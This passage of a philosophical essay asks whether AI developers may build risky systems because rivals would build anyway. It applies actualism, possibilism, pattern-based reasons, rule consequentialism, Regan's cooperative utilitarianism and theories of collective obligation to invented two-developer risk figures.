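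"We will be the careful developer" is therefore a prediction, and it needs evidence like any other. Developers tend to argue that competitive pressure will make their rivals build quickly and neglect safety. The same pressure would act on the developers themselves, so they have to explain why they would respond differently. Useful evidence would include what the company did the last time a competitor overtook it, whether anyone who could stop a launch has ever done so, and how easily management could change the rules. Written commitments are some evidence, but companies can revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

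A company knows more than outsiders about its own plans, but it may not know much more about whether it would keep to them, and it has an obvious interest in believing that it would. Baker says that his future self, despite their intimacy, "frequently lets me down". If a developer's record suggests no better than an even chance that it would stay careful, on the figures here it should hold back, however sure it is that its rival will build.

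## Ask whether other people's conduct may be taken as given

A developer that trusts itself to stay careful still has to decide whether to take its rivals' conduct as given. Doing so means considering only how they would respond to each thing the developer might do. If a rival would stop when the developer stopped, an actualist counts that in favour of stopping. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether it also matters that a rival *could* stop when everyone knows that it would not.

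### The case for taking it as given

The main argument for taking a rival's conduct as given is that a developer can choose only its own acts. Similarly, a sailor has to plan her route for the wind she expects rather than the wind she would like. People differ from the wind in many ways, but if nothing the developer does will change its rival's mind, those differences don't give it another option.

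Ignoring what others would do can also bring about the worst outcome. In *What Pedro Could Do*, Woodard supposes that it might be better if all British drivers drove on the right, because they would then have fewer accidents abroad. It would still be crazy for one driver to start alone. In the two-developer example, a careful developer that holds back only because its rival could do the same brings about the 14% risk, the highest in the table.

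Securitists give this argument some support, since they treat the part of a person's future conduct that she cannot now secure as if it were someone else's. If lack of control is a good enough reason to take her own conduct as given, it is at least as good a reason to take a rival's as given. But by the same test, a developer may not take its rival's conduct as given if it could get the rival to stop by offering to stop too or by accepting joint inspections.

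But the argument from control shows only that the rival's restraint is not one of the developer's options. The rival's ability to stop could still bear on the reasons for and against the options the developer does have.

### Reasons from effects and reasons from patterns

In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard argues that philosophers made the dispute harder by asking only what people ought to do. "Ought" expresses a verdict, and we normally assume that verdicts cannot conflict. If Smith ought to decline the charity's invitation, it can't also be true that he ought to accept. Reasons, the considerations behind a verdict, often do conflict, so Woodard restates both views as claims about reasons. When a person's overall reason depends on his own later response, actualists think it depends only on how he would respond, while possibilists think it depends only on how he could best respond.

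Both claims contain the word "only", so there is room between them. Someone could hold that what Smith would do matters in some cases and what he could do matters in others, or that both matter in the same case. Woodard calls these views moderate. A moderate recognises two kinds of reason:

- An *act-based reason* depends on the act itself, and usually on what it would bring about. Smith has an act-based reason to decline, because if he accepted, he would let the charity down.
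- A *pattern-based reason* depends on the act's place in a good pattern of acts, whether or not anyone will do the other parts. Smith has a pattern-based reason to accept, because accepting and then helping is the best course open to him.

The possibility of a moderate view is a bigger problem for possibilists than for actualists. Much of the point of acting is to change what happens, so it is hard to believe that an act's effects don't count. Pattern-based reasons are stranger, and an actualist who rejects all of them is at least consistent. Classical possibilists count an act's effects except when the effect is the agent's own later conduct, which they replace with the best she could do. Woodard calls this "gratuitously extreme", because they could say that the pattern matters without adding that the effects do not.

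He also draws on views about other people's conduct. Rule consequentialists look to what others could do, but they generally make exceptions when the stakes are high enough. Even Robert Nozick, known for his uncompromising view of rights, took the possibility of such exceptions seriously. It would be odd if the risk of disaster could change what we ought to do when others fail but never when we fail ourselves.

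Moderates, like actualists, have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. Woodard accepts this. He thinks the logic of "ought" should fit the reasons people have, and that philosophers should not use that logic to work out what those reasons are.

Possibilists about others face the same choice between a strict and a moderate view. On the strict view, only what others could do matters, so the British driver ought to move to the right. On the moderate view, a rival's ability to stop gives the developer some reason to hold back, but the rival's determination to build may also give the developer a reason to build. The moderate view is much more plausible, but it still needs an argument that what one person could do can give someone else a reason.

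### Jim, Pedro and the trolley

Woodard looks for this argument in a story that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. Jim must choose whether to shoot an innocent hostage. If he does, Pedro will release the other nineteen. If he refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams used the story against act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being overall. He allowed that perhaps Jim should shoot, but objected that act utilitarians cannot find any reason for Jim *not* to shoot, when Jim clearly has a strong one.

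Jim also has a strong reason to shoot, since this would save nineteen people, and Woodard asks what could explain both reasons. Most philosophers have tried to explain the reason not to shoot by something about Jim, such as his integrity or his special responsibility for his own actions. Woodard objects that this doesn't explain why it matters that Pedro is a person. Suppose instead that a trolley set rolling by the wind will kill all twenty people unless Jim first shoots one of them. The numbers and Jim's relationship to his own act are the same, but it is less troubling to say that he should shoot.

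Woodard's explanation is that Pedro, unlike the trolley, could spare everyone. "Could" here means that only Pedro's own will prevents him. Someone who says she could hold her breath for three minutes is making the same kind of claim. The word does not express uncertainty, as it does in "it could rain tomorrow", because we know what Pedro would do.

Woodard first compares Jim's options by assuming that Pedro responds in the best way he could. Pedro's best response is to shoot nobody whatever Jim does, so one person dies if Jim shoots and nobody dies if he refuses. This comparison favours refusing, but it has two faults that Woodard also finds in possibilism. It leaves out the fact that Pedro will kill twenty people if Jim refuses, which is among the most important facts Jim has to deal with. It also fails to explain how an outcome that is not going to happen can give anyone a reason.

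Jim's refusal would not cause everyone to survive, but everyone would survive if both he and Pedro refused to shoot. His refusal is part of that pattern of acts, which is open to the two of them, and he would make the pattern impossible by shooting. If it makes sense to care about which patterns one's acts belong to, this would explain why Jim has a reason to refuse. People do seem to care about this. We are reluctant to take part in a wrong even when our part changes nothing. Kantians think we have a duty to develop our talents, which concerns a whole life more than what someone does on a particular afternoon.

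Jim also keeps his reason to shoot, because that reason depends on what Pedro would do. Woodard holds that both single acts and larger patterns of action can provide reasons, and he calls this pluralism about the unit of action. Both of Jim's reasons come from the value of the hostages' lives, which Woodard thinks is more faithful to the case than setting Jim's integrity against nineteen lives. Similarly, a developer's reason to hold back and its reason to build can both come from concern for the people at risk. A company that holds back may therefore be wrongly accused of caring more about its own integrity than about safety.

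### Objections and limits

A critic might say that we can distinguish Pedro from the trolley without asking what else he could do, because Pedro would murder the twenty people if Jim refused, whereas the trolley would only kill them. Woodard replies with a variation on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In it, Pedro would still murder the twenty and be responsible for doing so, but a hidden mechanism would stop him if he tried to do anything else. Jim's situation now seems a little closer to the one with the trolley, and if so, it does matter what Pedro could do. Woodard admits that philosophers dispute whether people in such examples are responsible, and that his reply is weaker if they are not.

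A developer could be in a similar position to Frankfurt's Pedro. It might be racing eagerly while its government stood ready to seize the project if the company tried to stop. The system would then get built whatever the company decided, unless the government also held back. Someone who says "your rivals could stop" therefore needs evidence that they could, just as the developer needs evidence that they wouldn't.

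The contrast with the trolley may also have a simpler explanation. Pedro is coercing Jim, and giving in to coercion usually encourages more of it. That wouldn't happen in Williams's story, but we may still be reluctant to give in. If so, we can infer less from the story about developers, whose rivals are mostly not trying to make them do anything.

Woodard claims only that his account is at least as promising as those that focus on Jim. He does not decide whether Jim should shoot. He also does not settle in this paper which patterns can provide reasons, though any two acts form some pattern and most patterns are obviously irrelevant.

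Many philosophers would add a *Willingness Requirement*, on which a pattern gives someone a reason to play her part only if the others are willing to play theirs. Pedro is not willing, so Woodard has to reject the requirement to explain Jim's reason. The requirement would also help a developer who argues from the premise that others would build risky AI no matter what it did. If the premise is true, the developer's rivals are unwilling to hold back, so the pattern of general restraint gives the developer no reason to hold back either. If the rivals would stop provided that the developer did, they may well be willing, but then the premise is false.

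### How much a pattern can weigh

Woodard later changed his mind because of an argument by Alexander Dietz. Jedenheim Edling (2019) sets out the argument with numbers in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*. A million lives are at risk, and you and I must each choose between two acts, A and B. If we both choose B, everyone lives. If we both choose A, a hundred people live. If we choose differently, everyone dies. If you are going to choose A, I should clearly choose A too, because that saves the hundred.

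But choosing B is my part in the pattern that would save a million. Suppose my pattern-based reason is only a thousandth as strong as our shared reason to save everyone. It has a strength of 1,000, while my reason to save the hundred has a strength of 100. So I ought to choose B, even though everyone then dies. A smaller fraction would not solve the problem, because the same thing happens if enough lives are at risk.

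Dietz's *What We Together Ought to Do* concluded that I may have a reason to do my part in what we together have reason to do, but only when others will do theirs. According to Dietz's *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* (2023), this argument persuaded Woodard to give up the view that we have reasons to take part in merely hypothetical patterns. Anyone who cites Woodard's early papers against a developer is therefore relying on a position he no longer holds.

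Dietz's revised principle has its own problems. Jedenheim Edling imagines that you and I can each shoot the same person, that either shot would be fatal, and that you are going to shoot. The two of us have a reason to avoid the combination in which you shoot and I do not, since the victim dies. The principle therefore implies that I have a reason not to refrain from shooting. That seems wrong, because my refraining contributes nothing to the death. A developer might similarly say that holding back would make it part of a bad pattern, in which only careless companies build. If holding back does make the world less safe, that is already a reason against it, and describing it as participation in a bad pattern adds no further reason.

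Dietz now thinks that actual patterns cause trouble too. Derek Parfit imagined someone who could either join a party rescuing a hundred miners or save ten other people by himself. If he didn't join the party, another person would take his place. He should save the ten, even though joining the rescue would be part of a good pattern that will actually occur. Jim's case is the reverse, since shooting would make him part of something terrible but would save nineteen people. Dietz keeps both hypothetical and actual pattern-based reasons, but lets sufficiently weighty act-based reasons override them. He grants that any threshold will look arbitrary, and that it is unclear what deeper justification it could have.

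We can apply this to the two-developer example by supposing that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. If the rival is going to build, holding back raises the risk from 10% to 14%, which means 40 million more expected deaths. If both developers held back instead of both building, the risk would fall from 10% to 2%, which means 80 million fewer. Let *k* be the strength of the careful developer's pattern-based reason as a fraction of the value of that pattern. It should hold back only if

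*k* × 80 million > 40 million

so *k* must be greater than one half. There is no obvious way to determine *k*, and a critic who wants to say that the developer must hold back has to defend a very high figure.

On Dietz's newer view, 40 million expected deaths would exceed any plausible threshold, so the developer ought to build. Even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk would mean a million expected deaths. With stakes this high, the pattern-based reason can determine what the developer ought to do only when building makes no difference to the risk, or when nobody can tell whether it makes things better or worse.

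Such cases may be common, because these risks are hard to estimate. A developer that says "the danger will be the same whether or not we join in" has no safety reason to build. Its rivals' ability to stop is then a reason against building, and there is little reason in favor besides the developer's own profits. If a race is already under way, the developer would also be joining a bad pattern that actually exists, which it would have a reason not to do even if its rivals were unwilling to stop.

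### Rule consequentialism and its exception for disasters

In a simple version of rule consequentialism, an act is right if and only if the best set of rules permits it, and the best set is the one that would have the best consequences if everyone complied. It may seem strange that the good consequences a rule would have if everyone complied give anyone a reason to follow it in the actual world. Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, thinks the best explanation is a pattern-based reason. For instance, I have a reason to keep a promise because I would be playing my part in the good pattern of everyone keeping promises.

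A plausible rule is that no developer should build AI that they think risks catastrophe. If both developers in the example followed it, the risk would be 2%. A simple rule consequentialist would therefore tell the careful developer to hold back, even though the rival will build and the risk will be 14%.

The obvious complaint is that this puts the rule above the people it is supposed to protect. Rule consequentialists reply that the best set of rules would include an exception allowing people to break the other rules when necessary to prevent disaster. Woodard (2022) explains in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* that Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the theory, has an independent argument for this exception, which is that a code with it would have better consequences than one without it.

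How large a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Hooker thinks a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger one to justify stealing and a much larger one to justify seriously injuring innocent people. He accepts that the exception for disasters is vague. According to *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022), he does not think this undermines the theory, since rule consequentialists can admit that morality is imprecise.

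The exception for preventing disasters supports much of the developers' argument. Woodard points out that rule consequentialists usually base the reason to keep a promise on a world where nearly everyone keeps theirs, but they base the reason to break one to prevent a disaster on the actual world, including the people who are behaving badly. When disaster threatens, they therefore take other people's conduct as given, as actualists always do.

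An AI catastrophe would surely be large enough to count, but its size alone does not make the exception favour building. The exception does favour building if the rival is going to build and the careful developer would lower the risk from 14% to 10%. Even then, building might not prevent the disaster, and the developer's own system might cause one. Hooker's higher threshold for harming innocent people is therefore relevant, although 40 million expected deaths might well exceed it.

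The exception can also favour holding back. A company may have promised its customers a new system or its investors a share of the profits, or a government may have ordered it to build. These are normally reasons to build, but if building would raise the risk of catastrophe, the company should break its promises or disobey the order. A developer that would cut corners is in this position, because its system would raise the risk from 14% to 18%. For any given developer, the exception favours building if that would lower the risk of catastrophe and holding back if it would raise it, whatever the size of the catastrophe.

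If the rules let any developer build whenever it expected its rivals to, two developers that wrongly suspected each other would both build. But with no exception at all, careful developers would have to stand aside for any company that ignored the rule. Hooker evaluates rules on the assumption that 90% of people accept them, because a moral code has to deal with those who don't. In an industry of ten developers, one that ignored the rule might be enough to create the danger. The best rules would therefore probably allow an exception only for developers that had strong evidence that their rivals would build and had first tried safer remedies, such as asking a government to intervene.

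Woodard objects that the size of the harm can't alone determine when to break a rule. If someone will hurt you unless I lie, I ought to lie to protect you. But suppose someone will hurt me unless I lie, and the pain would be even worse than yours. I may still be free to tell the truth and accept it. So it also matters who is harmed if I keep to the rule, and perhaps whether they consent to the harm or deserve it.

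This objection helps a developer's case if its prediction is right. A company may give up its own revenue to keep a rule, but holding back would then also put everyone else in greater danger. However, the public has not consented to the risks of building, either, and the company would be paid for imposing them.

### Four combinations

Whether a developer should build therefore depends on two separate choices. It can consider its own later conduct as it would be or as it could best be, and it can treat others' conduct either way too. The table applies the four combinations to the two-developer example, where the rival would build regardless of what the careful developer did. In each cell, the first figure is the risk that someone reasoning this way would assign to building, and the second is the risk she would assign to holding back. The last column assumes, as before, that the developer would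 cut corners only if the rival was building too.

| Own conduct | Others' conduct | Who reasons this way | If the developer would stay careful | If it would cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it would be | As it would be | Actualists | 10% against 14%: build | 18% against 14%: hold back |
| As it could best be | As it would be | Classical possibilists | 10% against 14%: build | 10% against 14%: build |
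| As it would be | As it could best be | Actualists about themselves who are strict possibilists about others | 8% against 2%: hold back | 8% against 2%: hold back |
| As it could best be | As it could best be | Strict possibilists about themselves and others | 8% against 2%: hold back | 8% against 2%: hold back |

If the developer would stay careful, the first two combinations permit building, whether the developer considers what it would do or what it could do, since these are the same. If it would cut corners, only the classical possibilist's combination permits building, and the real risk would then be 18%. A securitist would use the first row if the developer could do nothing now to keep itself careful, and the second row if it could do something now and did it.

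Someone who accepts both act-based and pattern-based reasons does not fit in any single row. If the developer would stay careful, she has to weigh the four percentage points in the first row against the value of the third row's pattern, in which both developers hold back. If the developer would cut corners, both kinds of reason favour holding back.

The last two combinations rule out building here only because the risk is lowest if nobody builds. Suppose instead that AI could prevent some other disaster, so that the risk was 12% if neither developer built and the other figures stayed the same. The best pattern would then be for the careful developer to build and the rival not to, with a risk of 8%, so even a strict possibilist about others would tell the careful developer to build.

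## Ask what the developers ought to do together

So far the careful developer has treated its rival's choice as settled. But the rival may be building because it expects the careful developer to build. Both predictions can then be correct, and each developer can say it did the best it could given what the other would do. The risk is still 10%, though together they could have reduced it to 2%. A critic who cannot fault either decision may still think the developers did something wrong together.

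### Two buttons

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) studies this problem with an example about two people, Whiff and Poof. Each can push his button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose that neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he did the best he could given Poof's choice, and so did Poof given his. But if both had pushed, the value would have been 10. In that case too, each would have done the best he could given the other's choice, so both outcomes are stable.

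Everyone in a group can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires without the group achieving its best possible result. Regan also argues that whenever a group does achieve that result, every member has done what act utilitarianism requires. Like act utilitarianism, the simplest version of actualism does not guarantee the best result, because it compares the options of one person at a time.

It may seem obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push, and Regan agrees, but he points out that act utilitarianism is not what makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either. An agreement to push would help, but both men could break it and still satisfy act utilitarianism, because each would have done the best he could given that the other didn't push. Two developers that promised each other to hold back and then both built could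 make the same excuse.

The two-developer example needs a small change to have two stable outcomes. With the original figures, both developers would hold back if they cared only about the risk. Suppose instead that the developers are equally careful, and that a powerful system is most dangerous when only one developer has built it, because nobody else knows enough to check its work.

| | Second developer holds back | Second developer builds |
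|---|---|---|
| First developer holds back | 2% | 14% |
| First developer builds | 14% | 10% |

Both holding back is stable, and so is both building, although the risk is then five times as high.

In this version, neither developer needs to be confident that the other will hold back. If the chance that the other will build is *q*, holding back carries a risk of 2% + 12% × *q*, and building carries a risk of 14% − 4% × *q*. Building is safer only if *q* is above 75%, so a developer ought to hold back even if it sees only a one in three chance that the other will. Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay alongside its competitors only when it has strong evidence about them, which is a much stricter condition than these invented figures would justify.

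One might try to close the gap by counting consequences differently. In its marginal risk analysis, Anthropic considers what its own systems add to the total risk. Peter Singer and others have suggested that people who produce a benefit together should share the credit equally, and a critic could similarly assign each developer a share of the total risk. Regan gives two cases against counting by shares. In both, any sixty people out of a hundred can produce a benefit by taking part, and anyone who stays out can do one unit of good alone.

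- The benefit is worth 110 units and ninety-nine people are already taking part. The last person's share would be 1.1 units, so she should join, although her help adds nothing and she gives up a unit of good.
- The benefit is worth 50 units and fifty-nine people are already taking part. The next person's share would be about 0.83 units, so she should stay out, although joining would secure all 50.

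Shares of responsibility may be a reasonable way to divide the costs after a disaster, but they are a bad guide to what to do. Marginal reasoning gets the effects of one developer's choice right, but it doesn't cover the developers' choices taken together.

### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each person to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result they can, given how everyone else behaves. He sets it out as a procedure:

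1. Be willing to take part in a joint effort to produce the best result.
2. Find out who else is willing, understands the situation and can recognise the others who are willing.
3. Find out what the remaining people will do, or how they would respond to what the willing group does.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group in light of that.
5. Do your part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure successfully, they both push. More generally, the people who comply with the theory get the best result they can as a group, whether the group is one person, two people, or everyone. Regan calls this property adaptability. He offers a proof that no theory can have it if the theory only picks out an act for each person. Cooperative utilitarianism can have it because it also requires people to be willing to cooperate and to reach their decision in a certain way.

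*Doing Our “Best”?* (Hayward 2023) makes the related argument that, in political action, people who think about their options collectively can reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians. Act utilitarians often treat other principles as rules of thumb for finding the act their own theory recommends. Hayward thinks this response fails here, because the acts their theory recommends are not the only ones that could be said to produce the best results.

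*Co-operative Utilitarianism*, an online introduction to Regan's theory, explains that if Poof is unwilling to cooperate, Whiff should make the best of a bad situation by not pushing either. Regan describes Whiff as cooperating with "the empty class", because no one else is willing. He quotes the philosopher Colin Strang, who says that when a lifeboat needs a crew of two, a lone volunteer can only stand and wait. Similarly, if only one developer is willing to cooperate and its rival is certain to build, that developer ought to build too, because the risk is then 10% rather than 14%.

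A strict possibilist about others would disagree, since the rival could hold back. An actualist would agree about the lone developer, but would not ask whether it had been willing to cooperate. That question matters when two developers are each determined to build whatever the other does. Both satisfy actualism, because building is the best response to a competitor that builds, but they violate cooperative utilitarianism because neither was willing to cooperate. Regan makes the same point about a selfish Poof and a well-meaning Whiff. Both leave their buttons alone, but Poof is entirely responsible for the failure.

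Securitists would say that a developer may take its rival's unwillingness to cooperate as given, but not its own, because it can do something about its own. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore extends this to intentions, which he thinks we control as much as our acts. He mentions a submarine commander who can launch a missile only if the executive officer turns a second key at the same moment. The commander has to allow for what the officer will do, but neither he nor a developer's board of directors can treat their own refusal to cooperate as one of their circumstances.

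One unwilling rival also does not settle what the willing developers ought to do. Suppose one of four developers will build regardless. The risk is 14% if the other three hold back, 10% if they build three separate systems, and 6% if they build one system together and pool their safety research. The three ought to build together. If they build separately instead, each can truthfully say that nobody can run a joint project alone and that the fourth developer would never have stopped. The fourth developer's refusal explains why the three could not get the risk down to 2%, but they could still have got it down to 6%.

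Finding out who is willing is the hardest step. If Whiff and Poof are both willing but each thinks the other isn't, neither will push. Whiff has to judge whether Poof is willing, whether Poof thinks Whiff is willing, and so on without end. Regan thinks people can cooperate without completing this series, as long as they share a few correct beliefs and nobody is mistaken about what the others believe. He spends two chapters defending the procedure against the charge that it is circular. Even if he succeeds, competing companies are likely to make the mistakes that prevent cooperation, because they hide their plans and have reason to doubt each other's public statements.

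Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen raise a different worry in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024). They argue that philosophers who solve such cases by appealing to a cooperative attitude risk changing the subject by describing a different situation. In that situation, people's actual influence on one another is what counts, and even then cooperation may not be required if it has realistic drawbacks. This objection is fair for Whiff and Poof, who by definition cannot influence each other. It is weaker for developers, who can talk, publish their plans and let each other's inspectors in. A developer that has tried none of this has not shown that it is in Whiff's position.

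### Slice and Patch

Regan locates the failure in people's unwillingness. Estlund's *Prime Justice* (2017) describes a case where it is harder to say who has failed. A patient will die unless Dr. Slice operates and Dr. Patch stitches up the wound. If neither acts, the patient will die without much pain. If Slice operates and nobody stitches the wound, the patient will die in agony. Slice and Patch are each going to play golf whatever the other does.

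Slice ought not to operate, because Patch will not be there to stitch. Patch has no reason to turn up, because there will be no wound. So they may as well play golf, and the patient dies although they could have saved him. Most people feel that this is wrong, but three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
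- No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Estlund notes that conditional obligations don't help. Each doctor ought to do his part if the other does, but neither does his part, so neither has broken that obligation. The developers' case has the same structure. Both developers building, at a 10% risk, corresponds to both doctors playing golf. One developer holding back alone, which raises the risk to 14%, corresponds to operating without stitches. If each developer accepts that it would have to hold back if the other did, each can also say it hasn't broken that obligation.

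Estlund leaves the puzzle unsolved, but Frank Jackson, who co-wrote the best-known statement of actualism, had already proposed a solution. "Group Morality" (1987) argues that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly. For example, if everyone on a motorway is driving too fast, a driver who slowed down alone could cause a crash, so each is right to keep up, but together they ought to slow down. On this view, Slice and Patch do wrong as a pair because the pair had a better option, though neither does wrong individually, since neither could have done better alone.

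Vuko Andrić, in the collection that Campbell and Torpman edited, classes Jackson among the philosophers who think loose groups can have duties that aren't based on any duties of their members. This makes Jackson's solution tidy, but it also means that every developer could agree that the developers together ought to stop without having to do anything differently.

Estlund calls a requirement concessive when it applies only because someone has done wrong or will do wrong. We ought to lock a borrowed bicycle, for example, because there are thieves. The requirement to behave well, which the doctors fail to meet, isn't concessive, and it still applies when people ignore it. Estlund adds that meeting a concessive requirement can be fully right, not just second best. A developer that builds to limit the damage from reckless rivals could therefore be entirely right to do so. But its defence then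 depends on the claim that its rivals are doing wrong, so it can't also maintain that the industry as a whole is behaving acceptably.

Regan's theory suggests a better answer than Jackson's about who failed. Both doctors did, because neither was willing to do his part and each could have been. If we accept this, we have to reject the claim that nobody had an obligation to do otherwise, and hold that people can be obligated to be willing. This fits how we would judge a case in which Slice had scrubbed in and was waiting by the operating table while Patch played golf. We would blame only Patch, although the patient would still not get his operation.

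When each developer justifies building risky AI by saying the others would build it anyway, we can ask each one whether it would hold back if the others did. Suppose there are two developers. If only one would hold back, only the other has failed. If neither would, both have failed, even though each predicted the other's conduct correctly. Each developer's unwillingness makes the other's excuse true. If both would hold back but each wrongly thinks the other wouldn't, each has failed to learn that the other is willing, and whether we should blame them depends on how hard they tried to find out.

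Holden Karnofsky has said he would prefer an industry-wide pause if one looked possible, and Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown. Both are claiming to be willing in this sense, but such claims are easy to make when nobody expects to have to act on them. A company's lobbying is better evidence of whether it is willing. If it opposes a law that would stop it and all its competitors at the same time, it probably wouldn't stop if they did.

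### Whether rivals can have an obligation together

A collective obligation is one that several agents have together and that none of them can fulfil alone. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, thinks that only organised groups can have such obligations. If a group ought to do something, it must be able to do it, and she thinks a mere collection of people cannot act. On her view, a group becomes an agent when three conditions hold:

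- Someone sets goals for the group and a procedure for assigning roles.
- At least two people intend these goals, and the roles that the procedure gives them, to guide their own decisions.
- Someone assigns the roles.

Lawford-Smith accepts that we sometimes say "we ought to" as shorthand for "each of us ought to". The shorthand works if success requires a contribution from every member, or if every contribution does some good whatever the others do. If every additional developer that held back made the world safer, then "the industry should hold back" could mean that each developer should. But the developers' defence depends on the claim that holding back alone makes things worse, and if that claim is true, the shorthand doesn't work.

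Under these conditions, companies and governments can have obligations. Five competing companies cannot have one together until they have a common body that assigns them tasks and that they follow. Two hostile states cannot either, although an alliance with a working council might. So "the developers ought to stop" would not be true of anyone. That seems too convenient for the developers, which could avoid a collective obligation just by staying disorganised.

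Gunnar Björnsson argues in *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) that loose groups can have obligations. He imagines three people who live around a lake and learn that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop using it, so no one can save the fish alone, but together they can. If the fish died because the three didn't care enough, we would blame them. Björnsson links obligation closely to blame, so he concludes that they share an obligation to save the fish.

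The three neighbours don't need to act as a team to fulfil their shared obligation. In one version, each of them expects the fish to die anyway but stops polluting because she doesn't want to contribute to the harm, and the fish survive. Competing developers could likewise fulfil a shared obligation without trusting each other or signing an agreement. Björnsson also considers a neighbour, Debra, who has never used the solvent and can do nothing to help. She doesn't share the obligation. A small laboratory that could neither build a dangerous system nor stop one would be in her position. A chip supplier that could cut off every developer's hardware might well share the obligation.

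Anne Schwenkenbecher gives the members' reasoning a larger role. In her *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, ten strangers see a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car, which they can lift only together. If one of them thinks in what she calls the I-mode, he asks how best to respond to what the others are likely to do. In the we-mode, he asks what they could best do together and works out his own part from that. Schwenkenbecher holds that agents are jointly obligated to do something if they can do it only together and each has sufficient reason to rank it above the alternatives.

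Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, require that each member be able to see the situation from the group's point of view and to consider what the group ought to do. In their example, Agnetha and Benny are running into a burning building and cannot communicate. Together they can rescue one child from the first room or two from the second, but if they go to different rooms, no child survives. Like Whiff and Poof, they face two stable outcomes. Neither can work out what to do just by asking "What ought I to do?", because the answer depends on what the other will do, and the other is asking the same question.

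Agnetha could assume that Benny is equally likely to choose either room. The expected number of rescues would then be 1 if she chose the second room and 0.5 if she chose the first. But Blomberg and Petersson point out that she knows Benny can do this calculation too, which gives her reason to think he is more than 50% likely to choose the second room. That contradicts her initial assumption. If Agnetha and Benny instead ask "What ought we to do?", the answer is plainly to save the two children. Since they can both ask this question, they can have an obligation together without forming an organisation.

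The leading AI companies seem able to do this too. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and some of their executives already talk about what the whole industry should do. Merely disliking to think of itself and its competitors as "we" doesn't excuse a company, because Blomberg and Petersson require only the capacity. But Blomberg and Petersson doubt that conclusions about small, simple cases carry over to large ones. In their example, it is obvious to both people what they can achieve together, whose help they need and what each should do. AI developers, however, disagree about how great the danger is, and it is unclear how long they would have to hold back or what work they would have to stop.

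Rival states are a harder case. Officials on both sides can ask what the two countries ought to do together, but their job is to ask what their own country ought to do, and some political systems may give nobody the authority to ask anything else. Still, we do judge states collectively in hindsight. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) opens with the great powers of 1939, which denounced Germany's invasion of Czechoslovakia but did not intervene. They were not an organised group, because the League of Nations was too weak to coordinate them. Aas nevertheless thinks it clear that they should have intervened and that they share responsibility for what followed. That judgement would be hard to explain if only organised groups could have obligations.

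### What one willing developer owes

Even if the developers have an obligation together, it doesn't follow that a willing developer ought to hold back alone. Björnsson imagines that each of the three neighbours knows the other two will go on polluting. He thinks they still share the obligation to save the fish, since people can't cancel an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. But no neighbour is obliged to save the fish alone, because she can't, and she may have no reason even to stop polluting. If a small drop in pollution would kill the fish sooner, she may be obliged *not* to stop. Similarly, he notes that if the rich countries ought to prevent catastrophic climate change but most refuse, Sweden is not obliged to prevent it alone. So a developer can accept that the industry is doing wrong and still be right to build.

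According to Blomberg and Petersson, a collective obligation doesn't imply that any member has an obligation to contribute, or even to think in terms of "we". This view would do little to support critics who want to hold one company to account. Schwenkenbecher thinks that joint obligations do give rise to individual ones, though not always an obligation to do the final task. If three people are available to lift a table but only two can grip it, all three ought to ensure that two lift it and the third keeps out of the way. Someone who reaches the burning car first should call the others over and show that she is ready, rather than heave at it alone. On this view, a willing developer ought to look for partners even if it is permitted to build in the meantime.

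Aas tries to state exactly what a group member still owes when the others won't act. Her duty can't be only to do her part if the others do theirs. He imagines a tow-truck company where nobody cares about the job, so nobody does it or checks whether the others would. If their duties were conditional in this way, none of them would have to do anything. Aas takes this objection from Robert Goodin, who complained that badly motivated people could "let each other off the hook".

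Lawford-Smith had suggested in an earlier paper that each member must either do her part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas rejects this too, using a story about the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. They could kill him together, but they can't safely discuss it, and a failed attempt would end horribly. Each guard reasonably thinks that the others are decent men who might join in, but isn't confident enough to strike first. If many of them would in fact lose their nerve, the guards who really are ready to act have done all they owe, but those who would falter have not, even though both groups have the same evidence and neither group acts.

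Aas concludes that each member must either do her part, or be reasonably uncertain that the others will act and be prepared to act if she becomes sure enough that they will. How sure she must be depends on what would happen if she acted alone. A developer that builds because it expects its rivals to build meets this requirement only if it would stop once it had enough reason to think they would stop too. Sincerely believing that they won't stop is not enough, and neither is wanting a general halt if the company's debts or contracts mean it could no longer afford one.

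Aas also thinks that a group has an obligation only if its members' readiness to act would make the group likely enough to act. A handful of companies that were ready to stop could probably arrange it, especially under one government, but two states that were ready to stop might not manage it if neither could see inside the other's military laboratories. Aas's view might then not support an obligation for the states to stop, but they could still have reason to create a way of checking on each other.

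Andrić raises a problem for all attempts to base a group's duty on its members' duties. If the developers ought to stop because each ought to be ready to do its part, we can't also say that each ought to be ready because the developers ought to stop. We could instead say that each ought to be ready because stopping together would have the best result. Andrić objects that this fits some moral theories badly, since the best thing a group can do may go beyond its duty. The objection is weaker when the members would otherwise put other people's lives at risk, since most moral theories hold that we ought not to do that without a very good reason.

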